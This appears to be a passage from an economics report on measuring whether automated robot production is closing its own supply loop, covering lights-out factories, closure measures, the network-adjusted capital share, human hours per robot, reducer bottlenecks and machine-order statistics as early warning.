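
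Robots are in commercial use for one in five of the tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed. This is not an estimate of the share of industrial work that is automated, because they chose the tasks partly on whether enough demonstrations existed to judge them.

The review is more cautious than Binder partly because its standard includes reliability. In 2025, a roboticist published a set of household challenges for robots, and Binder points out that the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months. Rivière and Denain add that its robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average. One success shows that the robot's body can do the job, which is Binder's question, but a factory needs the robot to succeed almost every time.

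How reliable a robot must be to run unattended depends on how fast it works. A robot that handles 600 items an hour with 99% reliability fails six times an hour. To average only one failure in an eight-hour night, it would need to succeed 99.98% of the time. The required rate is lower if the robot can recover from failures by itself. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, runs a machining plant where the system tries again when a camera fails to locate a part, according to the company's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*.

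There have also been few demonstrations of robots transferring a skill to new objects or places. Rivière and Denain consider this limitation the main obstacle to wider use, although it matters less in factories that make the same product for years. They report disagreement about how much manufacturing would change if robots improved. Some argue that factories have already given most manual work to specialised machines, so few tasks that need dexterity remain. Others argue that general-purpose robots would let small firms automate work that could never justify a custom production line. Binder's breakdown partly supports the second view, since manual factory work still makes up about a sixth of the labour he counts.

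Some evidence points to faster progress. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots insert connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. This would be notable if an independent test confirmed it, because flexible cables are among the hardest things for robots to handle.

### Nights without workers

A *lights-out factory* is a factory, or part of one, that runs for long periods with no workers on the production floor. Companies use the term for machines that run unattended overnight, for single production lines that need no operators, and for entire plants. These differ greatly in how much human work they still need.

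Factories commonly run unattended at night, and have done so for decades. The newspaper report *Japan builds factory with no workers* describes a Yamazaki machine tool plant that was empty at night and needed 12 people over two shifts, where a conventional plant would have needed 250 on each shift. The company's Kentucky plant was empty from midnight to 8 a.m. in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*.

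The human work has usually moved to the daytime. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) describes Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts that had run machines at night for 18 years. Workers set up and test each job during the day, feeders supply metal bars overnight, and operators monitor the machines on their phones. If a machine stops, the operators decide whether to drive in.

A crew that works 40 hours a week but keeps its machines running for all 168 gets 4.2 times as many machine hours per hour of work as one that runs them only while it is present. About 76% of the output is then made while nobody is there. But human work per unit falls only to about a quarter of its earlier level, and only if the crew can prepare a full week's work in 40 hours. Running machines unattended on nights and weekends therefore cannot by itself reduce human work per unit to the one-twentieth level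 in the definition of onset.

### Lines without operators

Some production lines need no operators even during the day. *Assembly* describes a STIHL workshop in Virginia that makes chainsaw guide bars, where machines do everything from stamping to packaging. At a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands, the only production workers were a few quality specialists at the end of the line. In December 2025, Xiaomi presented a newer example, its appliance plant in Wuhan. The die-casting and sheet-metal workshops there run in the dark, according to RobotDyn's *Xiaomi’s New Factory Operates Smoothly in the Dark*, but they are only part of a six-workshop complex.

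Production lines that run without workers tend to make large numbers of similar things. IBM built a workerless plant in Texas in the 1980s to assemble keyboards, but soon gave up because the tooling could not handle variations in the product. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) still listed it as an operating lights-out factory, so old examples can remain in the literature after the plants have failed. General Motors planned an axle plant with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third, but the plant closed in 1992 without reaching that goal. A McKinsey manufacturing specialist told Assembly that removing the last 30% of operators is inherently expensive, which helps explain why companies often stop short of full automation.

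### FANUC and Xiaomi

FANUC's robot-making factories are the most famous supposed example of plants without workers. The first opened in 1981 and ran one or two of its three daily shifts unattended, with a planned staff of 100 supervisors. Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and eventually closed, and that FANUC opened a new version in 1998.

Trade publications, including the American machine tool association's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (AMT, 2021) and *Machine Design*, often repeat that FANUC's factory builds 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for 30 days. *Assembly* magazine instead gives a limit of 600 hours, or 25 days, and reports that people are present for maintenance and problems. Even if 50 a day is right, that is about 18,000 robots a year, or 3% of the number that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

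FANUC's own claims are more modest. Its *Introduction of Factories* says machining can run unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends, but workers still assemble heavy parts and spindles for some of its machines alongside collaborative robots. The machining plant at Tsukuba, which makes robot components, is highly automated. Vehicles carry parts between processes, and 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools, run for long periods without people. But FANUC says visual inspection and the inspection of screws are still difficult to automate. It also says its climate controls help prevent heatstroke, which suggests that people work there.

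Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, attributes FANUC's unattended operation partly to how the company stores and delivers materials, a factor most accounts had overlooked. A robot can work through the night only if enough parts are within its reach.

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is the best-documented recent case. When it opened in 2024, founder Lei Jun said that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to New Atlas. Xiaomi now gives an overall automation rate of 81%. Both figures could be correct, because a company can choose which processes it calls key.

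People still do varied work at Xiaomi's smartphone factory. They load components into the machines that fill circuit boards and move finished phones to the packaging equipment (Huy Duc, 2026, *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*). They also clean camera lenses under a microscope (Schmidt, *Factory visit at Xiaomi*). On a visit for Euronews, Zhakiyanova (2026, *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*) found about 220 workers in bright halls, where they oversaw a 310-metre line, inspected phones and dealt with faults.

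Schmidt also gives Xiaomi's comparison with a conventional line, which makes it possible to calculate labour per phone.

| | Workers | Phones per hour | Human work per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional line | 450 | 300 | 90 minutes |
| Xiaomi's line | 220 | 600 | 22 minutes |

If the worker counts cover several shifts, the minutes per phone are too high, but the ratio between the two lines stays the same as long as Xiaomi counted both the same way. Human work per phone has fallen by about 76%. The onset threshold requires a 95% fall and also counts work done by suppliers.

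Even the plant's output is uncertain. Zhakiyanova and Huy Duc report one phone every six seconds, New Atlas one every three, and All About Industries one every second. The plant would have to make one about every three seconds, day and night, to produce the 10 million phones a year that Xiaomi claims as its capacity.

A single factory can pass the 95% mark without starting any loop. Assembly reports that A.O. Smith opened an automated car-frame plant in Milwaukee in the early 1920s. There, 180 operators could make up to 10,000 frames a day, whereas the manual method had needed 2,000 people to make 3,000, so human work per frame fell by about 97%. The plant ran until 1958 but made only frames, using machines and steel that people elsewhere had produced.

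### How to count lights-out output

None of the statistics discussed so far measures how much output comes from factories without workers. The IFR counts robots, employer surveys estimate task shares, and industrial statistics combine the output of every kind of plant. Automation World's *Turning Out the Lights on the Factory Floor* calls true lights-out factories rare but gives no count.

China officially grades "smart factories", but its figures do not count factories without workers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件（2025年版）* (2025) sets out four tiers. The lowest requires real-time data collection, automation of key production steps and computerised management. Firms must also employ specialists in smart manufacturing. A rise in the number of such factories would therefore show that digital equipment was spreading, but not how many workers remained.

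To produce a usable statistic, statistical offices would need to measure each production line separately, because most plants combine attended and unattended work. They would record physical output, the hours the line ran with nobody on the floor, how often someone had to step in, and all human hours, including maintenance, programming, cleaning and contractors' work. If they left out contractors' hours, a plant could appear to lose its workers simply by moving its mechanics to an outside firm. Many statistical offices already collect output and employees' hours from factories, so the main additions would be contractors' hours and the number of interventions.

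Human hours per unit should be the headline figure, because the share of output made with nobody present can rank factories in the wrong order. Suppose six people spend four hours a day preparing a line, which then runs unattended for 20 hours and makes 1,000 parts. Another line makes 5,000 parts a day with one attendant always present. Both use 24 hours of human work a day. The share made with nobody present is 100% on the first line and zero on the second, even though the second needs only a fifth as much human work per part.

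## How far are robots themselves made by automated production?

A robot factory with hardly any workers can still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers. *Closure* is the share of its own needs that a chain of machines supplies, and different ways of calculating it give very different answers.

### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann, after whom the growth rate in Binder's calculations is named, asked in the late 1940s what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by loose parts, with an arm that assembles them, a tape of instructions, and a device that copies the tape. The machine follows the instructions to build a second machine, then gives it a copy of the tape so that it can do the same. This design shows that a machine can build something as complex as itself. But von Neumann assumed an unlimited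 supply of finished parts, and making the parts is most of the work in real industry.

In 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. In its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 100-ton "seed" lands with equipment for mining, refining, making parts and assembling them, and builds another 100 tons of factory in about a year. The group asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needed, in large enough numbers and fast enough. It considered it realistic for the factory to supply 90–96% of its own needs (its "closure"). Rockets would bring the rest from Earth. These "vitamin parts" would mostly be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings.

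Even a small need for vitamins becomes large as the factories multiply. At 96% closure, each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of vitamins from Earth. If the number of factories doubles every year, starting from one, they build one copy in the first year and 512 in the tenth, so the yearly shipment grows from 4 tons to about 2,050. Raising closure to 99% would cut every shipment by three-quarters, but shipments would still reach about 2,050 tons in the twelfth year.

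Chips would probably still be among the "vitamins" today, meaning the parts that a self-replicating system can't make and has to get from outside. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), fully automating chip production would mean that robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the chip plants. Forethought expects this to happen after AI has automated both software research and chip design, because it involves such varied physical tasks.

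### Four measures of closure

In this invented example, a chain of factories makes most of each robot and buys the remaining parts from outside.

| Measure | Supplied by the chain's own machines or factories | Total | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 196 kg | 200 kg | 98% |
| Kinds of part | 450 | 500 | 90% |
| Value | $21,000 | $30,000 | 70% |
| Human hours | 600 hours of work that machines have taken over | 1,000 hours if people did everything | 60% |

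Mass mattered to NASA because launching each kilogram is expensive. Counting the kinds of part is more useful to a country that fears an embargo, since one missing bearing can stop a robot. Measuring by value gives more weight to chips, which are light but expensive. But all three measures would reach 100% if the chain made every part itself, even if people did all the work by hand.

Only closure by human hours shows whether the number of people limits growth. It is also the hardest to calculate, because nobody knows how long people would need to make a modern robot without automation. The hours that people still work are much easier to measure and are enough to determine the limit.

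### Why the last few percent matter

Let h be the human hours that each robot needs, suppliers included, and let H be the hours that people can work on robots in a year. Yearly output Y then cannot exceed

Y = H / h

With 600 million hours available and 400 hours per robot, the limit is 1.5 million robots a year. Making more requires more human hours in total or fewer hours per robot. When the limit binds, the continuous growth rates satisfy

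growth of Y = growth of H − growth of h

If H is fixed, output can grow at rate g only if h falls at rate g. In yearly terms, 30% growth requires h to fall by 23% a year, because 1 / 1.3 = 0.77, and doubling every year requires h to halve every year. Over ten years of 30% growth, the 400 hours would have to fall to 29.

Halving h therefore allows output to double once, whether the cut is from 400 hours to 200 or from 4 hours to 2. Raising closure from 98% to 99% has the same effect as raising it from zero to 50%.

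The same arithmetic could make growth accelerate. If machines took over another five percentage points of the original work every year, the human share might fall from 20% to 15%, then 10%, then 5%. The limit on output would rise by 33%, then 50%, then 100%. But the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so progress could slow just as each additional point would raise the limit more.

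Onset is therefore a period in which h falls steadily. The one-twentieth threshold in the definition gives forecasters a convenient date within that period, but growth beyond the first few doublings depends on h continuing to fall.

Robot makers can also grow for some time without any fall in h, because H can increase while the industry is small. Suppose half of the $31,000 average price of an industrial robot pays for labour at $30 an hour. Each robot then takes about 500 hours of labour, and the 603,000 robots installed in 2025 took about 150,000 full-time-equivalent workers. The true number is probably higher, since many suppliers pay much lower wages, but the industry could clearly double several times just by hiring. A self-expanding chain would run short of workers much sooner, because robots are only a small part of what it has to build.

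### The network-adjusted capital share

No statistical office publishes h, but many publish how much each industry pays its workers, owners and suppliers. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, uses these figures to calculate a *network-adjusted capital share*, the part of a good's price that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain.

In an October 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell uses the example of a $5 cup of coffee. If, for illustration, $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity, the café's accounts show the $3 as a cost of supplies. But the bean farm also has workers, owners and suppliers, as does the company that made its tractor. Tracing each payment back by hand would never end, but an input-output table makes it possible to solve for all industries at once.

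For each good j, the network-adjusted capital share c_j is

c_j = k_j + a_1j c_1 + a_2j c_2 + … + a_nj c_n

where k_j is the share of the price that the maker pays directly to capital, and a_ij is the amount it spends on input i per dollar of sales. For all goods together, this becomes

c = k (I − A)⁻¹

where k and c list the direct and network-adjusted shares, A is the table of inputs from Binder's calculation, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last term is known as the Leontief inverse. It equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, so it adds up the maker, its suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

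An invented chain with three stages makes this concrete.

| Stage | To capital | To labour | To suppliers | Network-adjusted capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 70% | 30% | none | 70% |
| Parts | 40% | 40% | 20% for materials | 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 54% |
| Robots | 30% | 10% | 60% for parts | 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.54 = 62.4% |

Suppose the robot maker automates final assembly completely, and the 10% that paid its workers goes to capital instead. The share rises only to 72.4%, because the other 27.6% of the price still goes to people who make parts and materials. Automating the parts factories instead would raise the share to 86.4%, even though people would still assemble the robots.

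If the robot in this example sells for $30,000 and labour costs $30 an hour, people work 376 hours on each robot, 100 of them in assembly, 240 in parts and 36 in materials. Automating assembly leaves 276 hours, so the same number of people could make 36% more robots, which is little more than one year of growth at the onset threshold.

### Readings to July 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows two of these shares in *Tracking the economic singularity*, its monthly tracker of signs of explosive growth. The July 1, 2026 update describes the share for electronics as flat or slightly decreasing, and the highest share in any sector as flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The lab classed both as neutral evidence, with no sign of closure.

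Capital's share is far from 100%. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell put it at around 50% for American computer and electronic products and called it very stable. He told Epoch AI that the split between capital and labour for semiconductors alone has always been about 50–50. The semiconductor figure requires more detailed tables, which appear only every five years, so a change in chip factories in 2026 might not show up for years.

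Trammell presents the measure as a small addition to a list of indicators that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. It does not yet have a published method, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab researchers promise a working paper. Until they publish it, other economists can't easily check choices that can change the result a lot, such as how to count imported parts.

Neither series tracks robots separately. Annual American tables cover fewer than a hundred industries and combine robots with other machinery. The 38,500 robots that American factories installed in 2025 were worth about $1.2 billion at the average price, far too little to affect the figures for machinery as a whole. The highest-scoring sector could also be one such as housing or oil, where much of the income is rent. If that sector were already at 85%, a robot supply chain could rise from 50% to 80% without changing the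 maximum.

American tables could also miss a change that began elsewhere. Trammell concedes that he looked only at the United States, although Japan has automated many sectors further. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles similar tables that could be used to compare countries.

### The share can rise without automation

Several changes affect the capital share and human hours very differently. The next table applies them one at a time to the invented robot.

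| Change | Capital share | Human hours per robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 376 |
| Final assembly is fully automated | 72.4% | 276 |
| The maker raises the price to $40,000 and keeps the extra profit | 71.8% | 376 |
| The maker buys its parts abroad, and the measure counts only domestic income | 75% | 376 |
| Better machines halve labour and capital costs at every stage, and the price halves | 62.4% | 188 |

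A price rise increases the share almost as much as running an assembly line without workers, and moving the parts factories abroad increases it even more, though people work just as many hours as before in both cases. A shortage of robots, which is quite likely early in a boom, could therefore raise profits and push up the share before anyone had automated anything.

Rising land values can have the same effect. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and profit margins rather than productive equipment. Housing affects a robot's supply chain less than the whole economy, but mines and factories also pay for scarce land and mineral rights.

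Taxes can also distort the figures. Haver Analytics, a data company, notes that the official US labour share counts taxes such as customs duties as part of total income. Anyone who assumed that all non-labour income goes to capital would therefore mistake a tariff increase for a rise in capital income. Removing these taxes before calculating the shares avoids the error.

### Progress can leave the share flat

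In the last row of the table, human work per robot halves but the capital share does not change, because competition passes the savings on to buyers and payments to labour and capital fall together. This has happened with chips, where the human work behind each transistor has fallen enormously since the late 1990s, yet the capital share for computer and electronic products has hardly moved.

Automation can even lower the capital share. In the earlier ten-task example, the one task left to people ends up accounting for 92% of the cost. If machines are the only capital, capital's share falls from 90% to 8% while production becomes far less dependent on people.

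The flat readings are therefore weak evidence about how fast automation is progressing, but much better evidence that closure is far from complete, because a chain that paid no workers would have a share of 100%.

### A share of 100% would not prove closure

The Stanford lab says a network-adjusted capital share of 100% reflects a full self-replication loop. Trammell says a good with that share would still be produced if everyone on Earth died. But production would stop once the machines wore out, unless machines also made the replacements without human help.

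Standard input-output tables treat a new machine as an investment, not as one of the materials a factory uses up. The wages of the people who built a robot factory's machines are therefore missing from the robot's supply chain, and the factory's payments for the machines count as capital income. If making each $30,000 robot wears out $6,000 worth of machinery, and half the price of machinery pays for labour at $30 an hour, then replacing the machinery takes another 100 hours of human work per robot. This brings the total to 476 hours, but the capital share stays at 62.4%.

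One solution is to treat machinery as another input that production uses up. Baqaee and Malmberg (2025) show in *Long-Run Comparative Statics* that economists can analyse long-run changes this way. Applying this to the Stanford measure would trace spending on replacement machinery back to the workers who made it.

Even a closed supply chain might not show up in the national capital share. Trammell told Patel that once machines can make some goods without human work, people may have so much of those goods that they spend most of their money on services they want from other people. He does not expect this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure individual supply chains as well as the whole economy.

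### Counting human hours directly

Counting the human hours in each robot would avoid most of these problems. If ℓ lists the hours worked per dollar of output in each industry, and D is Binder's table of the goods needed to replace worn-out equipment, the hours behind a dollar of each good are

v = ℓ (I − A − D)⁻¹

Multiplying the entry for robots by the price of a robot gives h. All prices must be from the same base year, so that a change in profits or wages does not look like a change in work. The reference robot must also be equally capable every year. A new model that takes as long to build as the old one but does twice the work should count as two robots.

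The calculation needs four kinds of data.

- **Hours:** hours worked in each industry, including contractors and the people who install the robots.
- **Robots as a separate industry:** robot makers' purchases, separated from those of other machinery firms.
- **Equipment:** what machinery each industry uses and how quickly it wears out.
- **Trade:** hours worked in other countries on imported parts and materials.

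Economists have already done something similar on a large scale. *Value capture and value production in the world economy* (Rotta, 2025) estimates the direct and indirect labour behind goods and services in 56 sectors and 43 countries from 2000 to 2014. The estimates were made to test Marxian ideas about which countries gain from trade, but the accounting of hours is useful whether or not one accepts the theory. The main drawbacks for dating onset are that the data end in 2014 and the sectors are too broad to show robots separately.

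A survey could provide a more current figure. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the labour needed along AI's supply chain is a crucial unknown that nobody has seriously estimated. It suggests dividing the work among researchers by stage, such as chip fabrication or electricity generation. For robots, a survey could begin with the manufacturers and their direct suppliers. In the invented chain, those two stages account for 340 of the 376 hours (about 90%), not counting replacement machinery. Real chains have many more stages, so this first survey would probably miss a larger share of the labour.

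Hours per robot can also fall without automation. If a company makes ten times as many robots from the same design, its engineers' design hours are spread over ten times as many units. A survey should separately report design hours and the hours saved through simpler products or better management. If the remaining hours per robot fell by 23% a year for several years, production could grow by 30% a year without additional workers.

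## Can orders for robot parts and new factories give early warning?

A company that wants to make more robots first has to order parts, machine tools and often a new factory, so orders should rise months before robot output does. Some order figures also come out within two weeks of the end of the month, whereas the IFR takes almost nine months to publish its yearly count. But orders only give warning that production will rise, and ordinary investment by firms with human workers can also cause production to rise.

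### The parts that would run out first

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 how many humanoids the world could make each year from the present supply of each part. For each part,

ceiling = world output per year / number needed per robot

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids.

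| Part | Use in the robot | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Joints such as the elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Small joints such as the wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measuring the twisting force in a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | Measuring the position of a joint | 1.25 million |
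| Planetary roller screws | Turning rotation into strong movement in a straight line | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | The same, with simpler designs | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | Coordinating the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | Moving the joints | 4.5 million |

The lowest ceiling on production is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that they would not limit production even at a much higher level.

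These ceilings are too high because they include the world's entire supply, some of which goes into industrial arms that use the same kinds of reducer. If the average arm contained three cycloidal reducers, the 603,000 robots that factories installed in 2025 would have used 1.8 million of the 2 million, leaving enough for only 50,000 humanoids. Epoch AI also based its parts list on a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry adopted such designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

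Other factors make the ceilings too low. Public data on screws, sensors and motors are scarce, so the world may already make more of them than Epoch AI counted. Reducers are also much easier to make than chips, because they need only micrometre precision and no clean rooms. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand for robots surged. The ceilings are therefore most useful for showing which parts to watch. Making two million humanoids a year would take far more reducers than the world makes now, so reducer makers would have to expand first.

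### How much warning a new factory gives

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks robot factories in China could take six to nine months with unlimited funding, although ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

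The warning that orders provide is shorter than the construction time:

warning = L − a − r

where L is the time from groundbreaking to first output, a is the time before the owner orders the machines, and r is the time before the orders appear in published statistics. Suppose a Chinese factory takes eight months, its owner orders machines after two, and the figures come out half a month later. An observer then has five and a half months of warning. For a Western factory that takes 24 months and orders its machines after eight, the warning is fifteen and a half months. Waiting for three high monthly readings instead of one would cost another two months in either case.

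Even a few months of lead time could let an observer detect a surge well before the robot counts are published. In Epoch AI's scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 and manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity. The IFR would normally publish its figures for 2028 in September 2029, about a year and a half after machine orders from early 2028 became public.

Very large plans would probably be visible even sooner. Epoch AI calculates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building permits and satellite images would show construction on that scale before the machines arrived.

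Spare capacity shortens the warning, because a half-idle factory can double its output without ordering new machines. The Chinese reducer maker Leaderdrive increased its revenue by 56% in the third quarter of 2026 but postponed a new production line to 2028 and is using its existing lines more fully, according to *绿的谐波3Q收入增56% 工业与人形机器人双轮驱动* (2026), a summary of brokers' research from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

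### Series to follow

Machine tools cut the metal parts of other machines, including the gears in reducers. Orders for Japanese machine tools are especially useful because more than 70% come from abroad, so they can show an expansion in countries that import machine tools. The industry association publishes monthly figures, and dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026) reported the October total on 11 November.

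Two Japanese companies are important suppliers of reducers. Harmonic Drive Systems makes strain wave reducers, and Nabtesco makes cycloidal reducers for larger robots. Both report results every quarter. KIJIKUL's *ハーモニック株はなぜ下がる？* (2026), an article for Japanese investors, puts Harmonic Drive's orders for April to September 2026 at ¥50.4 billion, a record for the first half of its financial year.

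Orders received by robot makers come later in the supply chain but still before delivery. *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), from the Japan Robot Association (JARA), covers the association's member companies, and American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports orders from the United States and Canada. dpa-AFX's *Japan Or Machinery Orders Sink 0.3% In September* (2026) gives core machinery orders for Japanese industry as a whole, which exclude ships and power equipment.

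| Series | Published | Delay | Latest growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese machine tool orders | Monthly | 11 days | 42.5% (October 2026) |
| Harmonic Drive orders | Quarterly | 6 weeks | 71% (April–September) |
| Japanese robot makers' orders | Quarterly | 3 weeks | 36% by number (July–September) |
| North American robot orders | Quarterly | Several weeks | 25% by number (July–September) |
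| Chinese industrial robot output | Monthly | About 2 weeks | 29% (January–September) |
| Japanese core machinery orders | Monthly | 7 weeks | 13% (September) |

China's robot output is a coincident indicator because it counts robots already made. Its level is also hard to compare with the IFR's figures. 中财网 reports output of 795,000 robots in nine months, more than the IFR's count of worldwide installations in all of 2025, so the Chinese definition is almost certainly broader.

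Robot motors also need strong rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. Chinese customs publishes magnet export figures every month, but these are a poor guide to robot production. Cars and wind turbines use the same magnets, and magnets in robots made in China aren't counted as magnet exports. Export licensing can also reduce shipments even when demand is strong, as it did in 2025. China's total magnet production would be a better measure if it were available as quickly.

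### What is behind the present surge

Almost all of these series are growing fast, but robots are not the main reason. At Harmonic Drive, orders from chip-equipment makers rose by 147% in April to September 2026, and orders for industrial robots rose by 39%. Orders for humanoids and other AI robots rose by 31% but came to only about ¥1.5 billion, or 3% of the total. The company expects large-scale production of humanoids to begin between 2028 and 2030.

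Harmonic Drive Systems' filing for April to June, *2027年３月期 第１四半期決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026), attributes the growth in the company's orders to surgical robots in North America and investment in chips for generative AI. Orders for industrial robot parts in China fell. The chip boom has some relevance because an automated chain would need chips too, but people still build and run the chip plants.

Capacity has responded much less than orders. Harmonic Drive's orders in that quarter were 56% higher than a year earlier, yet the book value of its machinery and vehicles fell from ¥12.7 billion to ¥12.3 billion over the three months. Together with Leaderdrive's postponed production line, this suggests that reducer makers are not yet preparing for a huge increase in demand. Some companies are more optimistic. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that the manufacturer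 Apex Dynamics sees planetary gear reducers as a key source of growth, though a new factory would be stronger evidence than an optimistic outlook.

Share prices react faster than any of these series and are even less reliable. Harmonic Drive's shares rose 8% in one day in November 2025, after the company said it expected ¥2.5 billion of humanoid orders that financial year, according to Investing.com's *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). A year later the shares were 59% below their July 2026 peak, although total orders were at a record high.

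### Surges that ended in slumps

In the past, machine tool orders gave early warning of changes in production. *The Current Condition of the Japanese Machine Tool Industry* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2026) lets readers compare the two.

| Year | Change in orders | Change in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +10% | +9% |
| 2019 | −32% | −13% |
| 2020 | −27% | −32% |
| 2021 | +71% | +24% |
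| 2022 | +14% | +20% |
| 2023 | −16% | −3% |
| 2024 | 0% | −14% |

Production usually followed orders by up to a year. The order backlog gives a similar estimate of the current delay. In July 2026 it was ¥1,009 billion, about seven months of sales at that year's average pace.

Orders were much less useful for recognizing lasting growth. They rose 45% between 2016 and 2018, then fell by half over the next two years, mostly before the pandemic. From 2010 to 2025, orders grew by more than 30% in five years (2010, 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2021). A one-year rule would have given five false alarms, while a three-year rule would have given none.

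Harmonic Drive went through the same cycle. Its sales fell from ¥67.8 billion in the year to March 2019 to ¥37.5 billion the following year, then recovered to ¥71.5 billion by the year to March 2023, according to Harmonic Drive Systems' *有価証券報告書* (2023). The next year the company reported a 22% fall in sales and a net loss of ¥24.8 billion.

Equipment orders swing this much because they depend on how fast output is growing. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and replaces ten a year. If it wants to produce 10% more, it orders 20 machines, twice as many as usual. If it then stops expanding, it orders only 11 replacements the next year, a 45% drop, even though its output has not fallen.

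The present surge looks smaller over this longer period. If machine tool orders continue at their January to July pace, the 2026 total will be about 18% higher than in 2018. Machine tool prices have also risen by about a fifth since 2020, according to JMTBA's table, so the volume of orders may be no higher than in 2018.

### Rapid growth without machines that copy themselves

A surge in orders can also lead to several years of very fast production growth while people still do the work. Epoch AI collected cases in which demand for a complicated product suddenly rose, and compared yearly output growth before and after.

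| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Increase in the yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 25% | 180% | 2.2 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 157% | 347% | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 32% | 91% | 1.4 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 0% | 70% | 1.7 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 0% | 365% | 4.7 times |
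| Small drones flown by video link, war in Ukraine | 11% | 32% | 1.2 times |

The last column divides the annual growth factor after the shock by the one before it. For fighter production, that is 2.8 / 1.25, or about 2.2. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out synthetic rubber at the high end and drones at the low end. Six cases are too few to predict the effect of an increase in demand for robots. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more investment than any wartime product, but wartime governments can order car factories to make tanks.

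Growth after the shock exceeded 30% a year in every case, so such a boom would meet the rate condition in the definition of onset if it lasted three years. Only the conditions on human work and on who makes the machines would exclude it.

Installations of industrial robots grew by 11% in 2025, to 1.11 times the previous year's level. Multiplying that 1.11 by the same factor of 1.4 to 2.2 would give growth of 55–144% a year. After three years at that rate, factories would be installing between 2.3 million and 8.8 million robots a year, compared with 603,000 in 2025.

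Robot factories could probably find enough people for such a boom. Epoch AI estimates that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, and that building the plants would take about 40,000 more. Even 120,000 is less than 1% of American factory workers. Suppliers would need many more workers, but a country could still expand robot production greatly by hiring and training people.

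### Telling a boom from onset

Data on orders and labour are much more informative together than separately. In an ordinary boom, orders eventually fall back, and firms need more workers as they produce more. If robot-driven growth had begun, equipment orders would keep rising while the human labour needed per unit of output fell throughout the supply chain.

Orders would have to keep rising to sustain a constant rate of growth. In the earlier example, the factory could grow by 30% in a year if it ordered 40 machines, 30 for expansion and ten as replacements. If it kept ordering 40 a year, growth would slow to 21% in the second year and 15% in the third, because the same order would be smaller relative to the stock of machines and more of it would go to replacements. To keep growing by 30% a year, the factory would have to increase its orders by 30% a year. Observers should therefore compare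 orders with the stock of equipment in use.

Labour per unit also falls somewhat in an ordinary boom, since workers improve with practice. A common rule of thumb in manufacturing is that hours per unit fall by about 20% each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If a factory's output doubled every year, practice would cut hours per unit by 20% a year, but total hours would still grow by 60%. Doubling output every year without more workers would require hours per unit to halve every year.

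Japanese machine tool makers are far from this. In the first half of 2026, their orders were 36% higher than a year earlier, but they produced only 3% more machinery by weight, with about 1% fewer employees. Weight per employee therefore rose by about 4%, some of which may have come from overtime. In 2025 they had produced about 12 tons of machinery per employee, down from 17 tons in 2018. Weight is a crude measure because newer machines may do more, and many plants were less busy in 2025. But production value per employee was also lower than in 2018, even before adjusting for inflation.

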